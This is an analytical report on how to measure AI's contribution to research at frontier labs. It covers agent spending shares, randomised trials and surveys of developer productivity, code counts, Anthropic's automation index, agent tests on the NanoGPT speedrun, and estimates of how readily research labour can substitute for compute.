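The number of agents also depends on how the software divides up a task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models, describes a setting called ultra that coordinates four agents by default. Researchers who switch it on will use four times as many agents, but they probably won't get four times as much research done.

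### Counting by spending

One way to avoid deciding how many agents equal one researcher is to treat inference compute used for research as another input and weight its growth by its share of research spending, as with salaries and experiments.

The cost of running agents is uncertain. OpenAI values its researchers' usage at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. If both figures describe the same group, the average must be at least $940 a day, because a tenth of the group uses at least $7,000 and another four-tenths at least $600. Over 250 working days, that is at least $235,000 per researcher. The cost to OpenAI is lower if API prices include a large profit margin, but those prices are a fair measure if chips are so scarce that internal use displaces paying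 customers.

Spending shares are also less reliable when a lab is still learning what an input is worth. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Managers had little time to compare what the last dollar spent on agents bought with what the last dollar spent on anything else bought. Willison's best guess is that the late jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run, part of the increase came from a higher price rather than more work.

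### Why dividing by a wage fails

Bloom and colleagues' method of dividing research budgets by a wage works if the price of research labour moves with wages. But the price of an agent's work can fall quickly while wages rise. For example, OpenAI claims that the cheapest GPT-5.6 model nearly matched GPT-5.5's best performance on knowledge work at less than half the estimated cost.

Suppose a lab spends $1 million on agents one year and $2 million the next, while the cost of a given piece of work halves and wages stay the same. The lab now has four times as much agent labour, but dividing its spending by the wage gives only twice as much. The uncounted labour then appears as higher research productivity. After five years of such changes, the wage method would understate the growth of agent labour by a factor of 32.

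The error is even clearer when agents replace people. If a lab replaces a $500,000 engineer with $50,000 of agents that do the same work, its research effort stays the same, but the wage method records a drop.

### The value of one more agent

Spending shares measure the value of a small increase in an input, which can differ greatly from the average value of what a lab already uses. Suppose a researcher can check 20 results a day and each agent produces four, so five agents fill the day. With ten agents, the researcher still checks only 20 results, an average of two per agent, and an eleventh agent adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that additional compute similarly contributes less in labs if inference compute grows much faster than the number of people and people still have to do part of the work.

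Low prices widen the gap between the value of the average agent and the value of the last one a lab starts. A lab has reason to keep starting agents as long as each is worth more than it costs, so the last one may be worth only a few dollars an hour even if the first ones saved weeks of work. This is how Claude can write most of Anthropic's code while agents account for a small part of research spending. The growth calculation requires the value of adding 1 per cent more agents, which might be close to zero even if removing them all would slow the lab badly.

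### Human-equivalent hours

A more intuitive approach is to estimate how long skilled people would have taken to do the agents' work, and add those hours to the staff's own. The agents' runtime is a poor substitute for this estimate. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, for example, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

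How much more work the agents did than those two people depends on the unit. If the people worked 40 hours each, the agents' 800 hours were ten times as many. But the agents closed only 4.2 times as much of the gap, so their time was worth about 340 human hours if every percentage point was equally hard. (The last few points are often the hardest, which would make the agents' work worth more.) Measured by cost, the agents' effort equalled that of the two researchers if each person cost Anthropic $9,000 a week.

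Extending this method to a whole lab requires an estimate for every task, with corrections for failures and human help. At OpenAI, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. Crediting the agent with the full four to eight hours would count the human help twice, because the time people spent helping is already in the staff total.

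Agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If an agent builds a convenient charting tool that would have taken an engineer two days, the human-equivalent method still counts two days of research effort. Hours of work are also not interchangeable. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, so many hours of agent work may add coding and troubleshooting but little judgement about what to try.

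### Better models or more copies

Cunningham and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the quantity of AI labour for quality:

N = K × C^γ

N is the effective number of AI researchers, K is the inference compute that runs them, and C is the model's capability. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how many extra copies of the same model it would take to match a given improvement in capability. The larger γ is, the more copies are needed, and at γ = 0 a better model adds nothing to N.

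The size of γ depends on the scale for C. Cunningham and colleagues define C as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one extra ECI point has the same effect as multiplying N by e^γ. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one point equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Ten points are equivalent to 4.5 times as many copies at the bottom of the range and 20 times as many at the top.

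That range comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which estimated that for most language tasks, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute whenever the model runs. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, so 15 points are worth 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Solving e^(15γ) = 10 gives a γ of about 0.15, and solving e^(15γ) = 100 gives about 0.31.

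MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a newer comparison using a test of difficult science questions. A model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute needed 1.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to match the score the larger model reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, which implies a γ of about 0.18. The ratio of compute used would probably be lower, because a smaller model usually needs less compute for each token.

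This is weak evidence for a measure of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their range is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Villalobos and Atkinson's evidence included a program playing the board game Hex, image models with some of their connections removed, and repeated attempts at coding problems. None of it measured how well many weak AI researchers could replace a strong one.

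The trade-off also holds only within limits, which the formula leaves out. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could usually save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. They found a wider range only for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, where a million times as much inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. It is often easy to check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a research direction is the right one. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the formula implies that 67 to 4,400 copies of a two-year-old model could match a current one at research. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and great researchers applies here too.

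K also needs a unit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts a year's growth in "agentic inference capacity" at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity, so a lab that counted only its chips could miss much of the growth in AI labour. If K is measured in dollars, the formula may count some of the improvement in quality twice, because a better model may cost more per token.

### The example lab with agents

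In the year when the example lab doubles its researchers, triples its experiment compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency, the compute that runs its agents also grows 20-fold, or 3.00 in logarithms. Suppose agents account for 5 per cent of research spending, people for 30 per cent and experiments for 65 per cent:

growth of effort = 0.30 × 0.69 + 0.65 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 1.07

Dividing efficiency growth of 1.10 by effort growth of 1.07 gives an r of just over 1. If agents instead take 20 per cent of spending, people 25 per cent and experiments 55 per cent, effort growth is 1.38 and r is 0.8.

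In the last two rows of the table, better models also count as additional labour, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Both rows use an assumed gain of 14 ECI points in the agents' models during the year.

| What counts as research effort | Growth of effort, in logarithms | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Staff and experiments | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| Staff, experiments and agents (5% of spending) | 1.07 | 1.0 |
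| Staff, experiments and agents (20% of spending) | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Agents at 5%, adjusted for better models | 1.18–1.28 | 0.9 |
| Agents at 20%, adjusted for better models | 1.80–2.22 | 0.5–0.6 |

The lab and its progress are the same in every row. If the ratio of salary spending to experiment spending stays the same, r drops below 1 once agents account for more than about 6 per cent of total spending, even without the adjustment for quality. An outsider who didn't know the agents' share couldn't tell whether r was above or below 1.

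A larger share for agents lowers r because it means that more effort went into the same progress. But it also means that improvements in AI raise research effort more, which strengthens the feedback. A lower r therefore does not necessarily weaken the prospects for automated research.

Growth this fast also makes the averaging rule less reliable, because the spending shares change during the year. Suppose agents start at 1 per cent of spending, people at 32 per cent and experiments at 67 per cent, and compute prices fall by a third while salaries stay the same. By the end of the year, agents account for 6.3 per cent of spending, and r is 1.0 using the closing shares, compared with 1.1 using the opening ones. Economists usually average the two sets of shares, which works well for modest changes but less well for an input that grows 20-fold.

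### What the labs have disclosed

In its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't work out the size of the share from this growth alone. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, because no share can exceed 100 per cent, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50. A hundredfold rise could have led to either of the shares in the example lab, where agents use about 7 per cent of the compute for agents and experiments in the low case and 27 per cent in the high case.

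Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose only about 22-fold over the same six months. Larger models that need more compute per token could explain the difference. The two figures may also cover different people, since the post describes agents spreading to sales, marketing and finance. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 100-fold figure but leave agents out of their estimate of research effort. They think agents' share of spending is probably still low, and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

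Anthropic has instead disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that was the average around the clock, they ran for as many hours as 90,000 people working eight-hour days. But Anthropic rated Claude as leading only about a quarter of the company's AI R&D, so the count of agents greatly exaggerates their contribution.

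Neither company has published the share of research spending that goes to running agents, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it for any lab. The figure shouldn't be hard to produce. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider the distribution of compute relatively straightforward for companies to track.

Anthropic's other figures give a rough upper limit on the share of its research compute used for AI-driven work. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute used for AI R&D and about 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, it can't have used more than about half of the compute, because the safety work within it would then have used more compute than all safety work combined. The limit applies to compute, not spending, and is loose enough to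 allow either of the example lab's shares.

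## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers' work

Measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's researchers requires comparing how fast the same people work with and without it, which is hard to arrange now that many of them refuse to work without AI. The number of agents a lab runs and their cost don't measure this speedup. Published figures range from tasks taking 19 per cent longer with AI to tasks getting done 13 times as fast. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people measured and when.

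### Randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their working time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

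Random assignment prevents the mistake of comparing easy tasks done with AI to hard tasks done without it. But the result applies to the tools of early 2025, before developers routinely handed whole tasks to agents. It is now more useful as a reason to doubt self-reported gains than as an estimate of AI's effect.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time and the new developers 4 per cent less, so they worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both results are compatible with no effect. The interval for the returning developers, for example, runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

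METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers withheld some of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held tasks back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other people declined to take part, which METR had made more likely by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

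Holding back tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four, which is 26 per cent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of just 10 per cent.

Agents also made it harder to time the work. Developers often switched to something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Some produced work of different quality depending on whether they could use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

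METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would reduce the problem of people choosing which tasks to submit, but it would discourage even more of the developers who rely on AI from taking part, and a trial of the same size would be less likely to detect an effect. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because work done without it takes so much extra time.

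### Time saved and value gained

Estimates without a control group tend to be much higher. METR (2026) analysed January 2026 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, and estimated that they completed the tasks they used AI for 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's true productivity gain. People tend to use an agent where it works well, so the time it saves on those tasks is a poor guide to what it would save on the rest of their work.

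Even a correct figure for time saved can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) illustrates this with an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Suppose the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours, so by this measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But the website may be worth very little, and the academic could have spent those 4 hours on research.

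METR therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI on the tasks they did, but reported that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version, METR asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

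Most respondents evidently didn't think the gain in value was larger than the gain in speed, though in principle it could be, since AI might make valuable work possible that a researcher couldn't have done before. On one question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

These numbers come from an unrepresentative group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and academics and PhD students made up 37 per cent of the sample. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

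METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, when they were already using Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they were producing about four times as much as they would have without AI models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the comparison covered the kinds of projects staff would have been working on anyway.

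That condition rules out the academic's website, but not every similar task. For example, a researcher may stay on the same project and use AI to produce twenty extra charts that nobody needs. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower than four times, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the 4x figure is far too high if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. The essay makes this meaning precise with a thought experiment in which Anthropic loses all its AI tools but its employees speed up at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. It estimates that they would have to work about 1.55 times as fast for the company to get as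 much done as it does now, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone, though its author has little confidence in either number.

Other definitions give different answers for the same lab. Making the company four times as large would be much less useful than making the existing staff four times as fast, because many steps in a project must happen in order. Staff could also estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. These estimates tend to be high because last week's work includes tasks people did only because AI made them quick. METR suspects that some of Anthropic's respondents gave this kind of estimate.

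The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much overconfidence might matter. The developers thought tasks took about 0.79 times as long with AI, when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their relative speed by a factor of 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to 2.7 times, and a twofold gain in METR's survey to 1.3 times. But nobody has shown that the error is the same for other people with better tools. METR knows of only one study that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same people, its own trial of 16 developers.

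Redwood's estimate is also a guess, although it falls within the range from METR's survey. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times seems more believable than a gain of four times, but the evidence for it is still mostly people's opinions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, also says it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from the people doing the work.

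### Counting code

Anthropic has measured how many lines of code each engineer adds to its codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll a few months earlier, its researchers had estimated a gain half as large.

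The eightfold rise means that an engineer now adds 800 lines of code for every 100 added in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code in May 2026, so if that share applies to the typical engineer, at least 640 of those 800 lines come from Claude. That is more than six times the engineer's entire earlier output, so most of Claude's code can't be replacing lines that people used to write, and its value depends on what the extra code is for.

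AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface that other software uses to reach its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were probably useful, but they didn't advance AI research by four years.

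Extra code also creates extra work. Anthropic found that its engineers couldn't review changes as fast as Claude wrote them, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. In a test on past incidents affecting claude.ai, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The line count includes both the code that causes such incidents and the code that fixes them.

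The same surge has happened across the software industry. GitHub, the site where most of the world's developers store their code, recorded about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, 14 times the 2025 rate. The world's software is very unlikely to be improving 14 times as fast.

Code counts are better evidence of when work changed than of how much more productive it became. Anthropic's measure was flat for four years, then rose as agents arrived. Hiring can't easily explain the change, since the figure is per engineer. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so engineers have no obvious reason to inflate the number.

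### Rating who does the work

Another approach is to list everything that AI researchers do and judge how much of it AI has taken over. Economists often study automation this way with O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems and keeping a large cluster of chips working. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5.

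| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction from a person |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
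| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. The list may also become outdated as AI changes the work. For instance, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what they have learned. AI researchers may not need to, so a lab could automate its research without automating that task.

Anthropic used the scale to build its R&D Automation Index, one of three sets of figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint reports that over 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and that none of it was fully autonomous.

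*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic organised the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

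This could bias the index towards Claude even if the rating model is impartial. Agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, but a researcher who thinks of the right experiment over lunch may leave none. Anthropic could check for this bias by having the people who did the work rate a random sample of the same tasks.

The change may also have been less sudden than the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent suggests. For example, if a task counted as "led" once Claude did more than 60 per cent of it, an increase in Claude's share from 55 to 65 per cent across many similar tasks would reclassify all of them at once, although Claude would be doing only slightly more of each. So much work was already at the "collaborates" level that a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it up to "leads".

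Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures automation, and a task that Claude leads might still take longer than before or need three attempts. A lab would need separate data on time and results to show that automation had made it faster.

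### Tests of AI working alone

AI and people are easier to compare fairly when the AI does a whole task by itself, because both can work on the same problem. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

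The NanoGPT speedrun leaves far less room. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants build on each previous record, and between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) chose the contest because its records let researchers compare agents with people's past progress on a real research problem.

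METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find a few easy gains quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress, so agents are better value only on budgets below the horizon.

To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which together had taken about 140 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8 per cent. That is about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every recent record. These estimates were too low for the six records in the interviews, so METR scaled them all up by a factor of 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

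Each further 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of work while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This would make β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, close to zero over that range. METR doubts that the pattern would continue over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are rough.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover running the model and the chips for its experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and worked for up to five days. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that METR could confirm when it retested their solutions. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 per cent. At the rate METR estimated for people, they would have cut it by about 4 per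 cent for $10,000.

Not all the agents' gains were useful, either. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the remaining speed-up came from tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model once it was nearly good enough. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, largely of a few settings.

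Several features of the test make the agents look worse than they might in a lab. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would waste fewer of them. Earlier agents had contributed to the starting record, so some of the improvements that suit agents had already been made. METR's figure for human effort also leaves out research that contestants read about and most of their background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. But models may have seen the contest during training, which would make them look better. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an older record.

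The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement cost only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The agents' improvement was small, and its size doesn't depend on that estimate. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the speedrun so far. The test doesn't cover people working with agents, who may achieve much more together than either could separately.

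Making code faster is an unusually well-defined goal. Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in open-ended research, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

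Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so Mythos Preview's 64 per cent win rate doesn't mean that it has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent. If those rates held generally, the researchers would have to make poor choices about two-thirds of the time for the model to match them overall. The improvement between models on the same 129 moments is better evidence, because the selection was the same for both models.

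In Anthropic's April 2026 AI safety demonstration, agents did far better than two human researchers. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. A method that does well on a small test problem but fails at full scale doesn't improve the algorithmic efficiency of the lab's best models.

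OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. But people still had to step in during over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much help may still save a researcher a lot of time, but how much depends on how long each intervention takes, which a count of interventions doesn't measure.

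### From researchers' speed to a lab's pace

A randomised trial can show that AI caused people to finish certain tasks sooner, but not how much it helped with the rest of their work. Surveys can cover the whole job and are easy to run inside a lab. Changes in survey estimates over time are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves, as long as people's overconfidence stays about the same from year to year. For this reason, METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would also let it compare their forecasts with what they later report.

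Code counts and task ratings describe changes in how a lab works, and they could rise for years without its models improving any faster. Tests of agents working alone come closer to measuring research results, but only on problems with a clear score, and they omit gains from people and agents working together. An outside evaluator with access to internal records could combine this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did so, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

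None of these methods measures how quickly a lab's models improve. Redwood's essay estimates that if Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and larger training runs.

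## What limits the step from more research labour to faster progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why speeding up some research tasks doesn't speed up a lab's overall progress by the same factor. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 60 days' worth of the work four times as fast. That part now takes 15 days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the other 40 days would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

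Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude's output grew. The company also reports having far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. Bottlenecks like these can shrink. If code review took up 20 of the project's remaining 40 days, and an automated reviewer halved that time, the project would take 45 days and the speed-up would rise to 2.2 times. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

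Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size. A lab may be able to shrink that part, for instance by having its extra researchers plan experiments more carefully so that it needs to run fewer.

### Can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula:

effort = (⅔ × E^ρ + ⅓ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

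E is experiment compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The weights give labour one-third of research effort, which is about its share in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. At σ = 1, the formula becomes E^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

The table gives the increase in effort when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
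|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (poor substitutes) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 3.0 | 16 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers the lab runs. At σ = 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour brings effort almost to that cap. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and effort can keep growing in proportion to labour.

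The return to research effort, r, needed for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on σ. Ho and Whitfill assumed σ = 1 when they divided their estimates of r by three, so on that assumption the unadjusted r would have to be above 3. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an r above 1 is enough if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate on fixed compute only if proportional improvements get easier as algorithms advance (β below zero). Progress would then also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

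### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to wages and compute prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a lab responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. If the lab more than doubles it, σ is above 1, and if the lab doesn't change it, σ is zero.

They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for speed. For research compute, they assumed that every lab, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as Epoch AI estimated it used for training. That ratio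 comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

With compute itself as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee had risen by an even larger proportion, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

They then counted experiments instead. As models grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn what works at the frontier. If its research compute and its biggest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

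The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute can replace other inputs if it became cheaper, but that labs can't do without it if it became more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu couldn't decide which version to believe. The compute version has better data, but if it were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes the estimate completely. The experiments version depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, because this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every lab and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

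They also report that the results were qualitatively similar in every check, but the compute version's results varied more than that suggests. Calculating compute prices differently reduced its estimate of σ to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, but with a standard error of 0.67. The experiments version's estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

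Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask managers at the labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A doubling may be too small to give a clear answer. In the formula above, doubling labour raises effort by 18 per cent at σ = 0.4, 26 per cent at σ = 1 and 30 per cent at σ = 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the cases better, but managers have no experience of such a large change.

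### Getting more out of the same chips

People sometimes borrow estimates from other industries because there are no good ones for AI. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that if AI research were similar, and labour and compute had equal weight, progress on the same chips could never be more than about six times as fast as today.

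Davidson thinks any ceiling below ten times is implausible, given what an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips. He considers even 30 times a little low, and concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He bases this range on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurement. The range also depends on the equal weights. At σ = 0.83, equal weights give a ceiling of about 32 times, but a labour weight of one-third gives only about 7.6.

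Davidson's first reason for optimism is that experiments come to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic would reply that experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, which use the lab's full compute however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. However, larger training runs also made existing methods look more efficient, which could have hidden some slowing.

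A lab could also learn more from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that can predict the results of a frontier run from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full size. A one-time improvement raises the limit on progress but does not remove it, so extrapolation would have to keep improving as models grow. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and that more research could plausibly improve this, but they warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

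Better researchers might also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Estimates from manufacturing cover the effect of adding workers to a factory, but not the effect of making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

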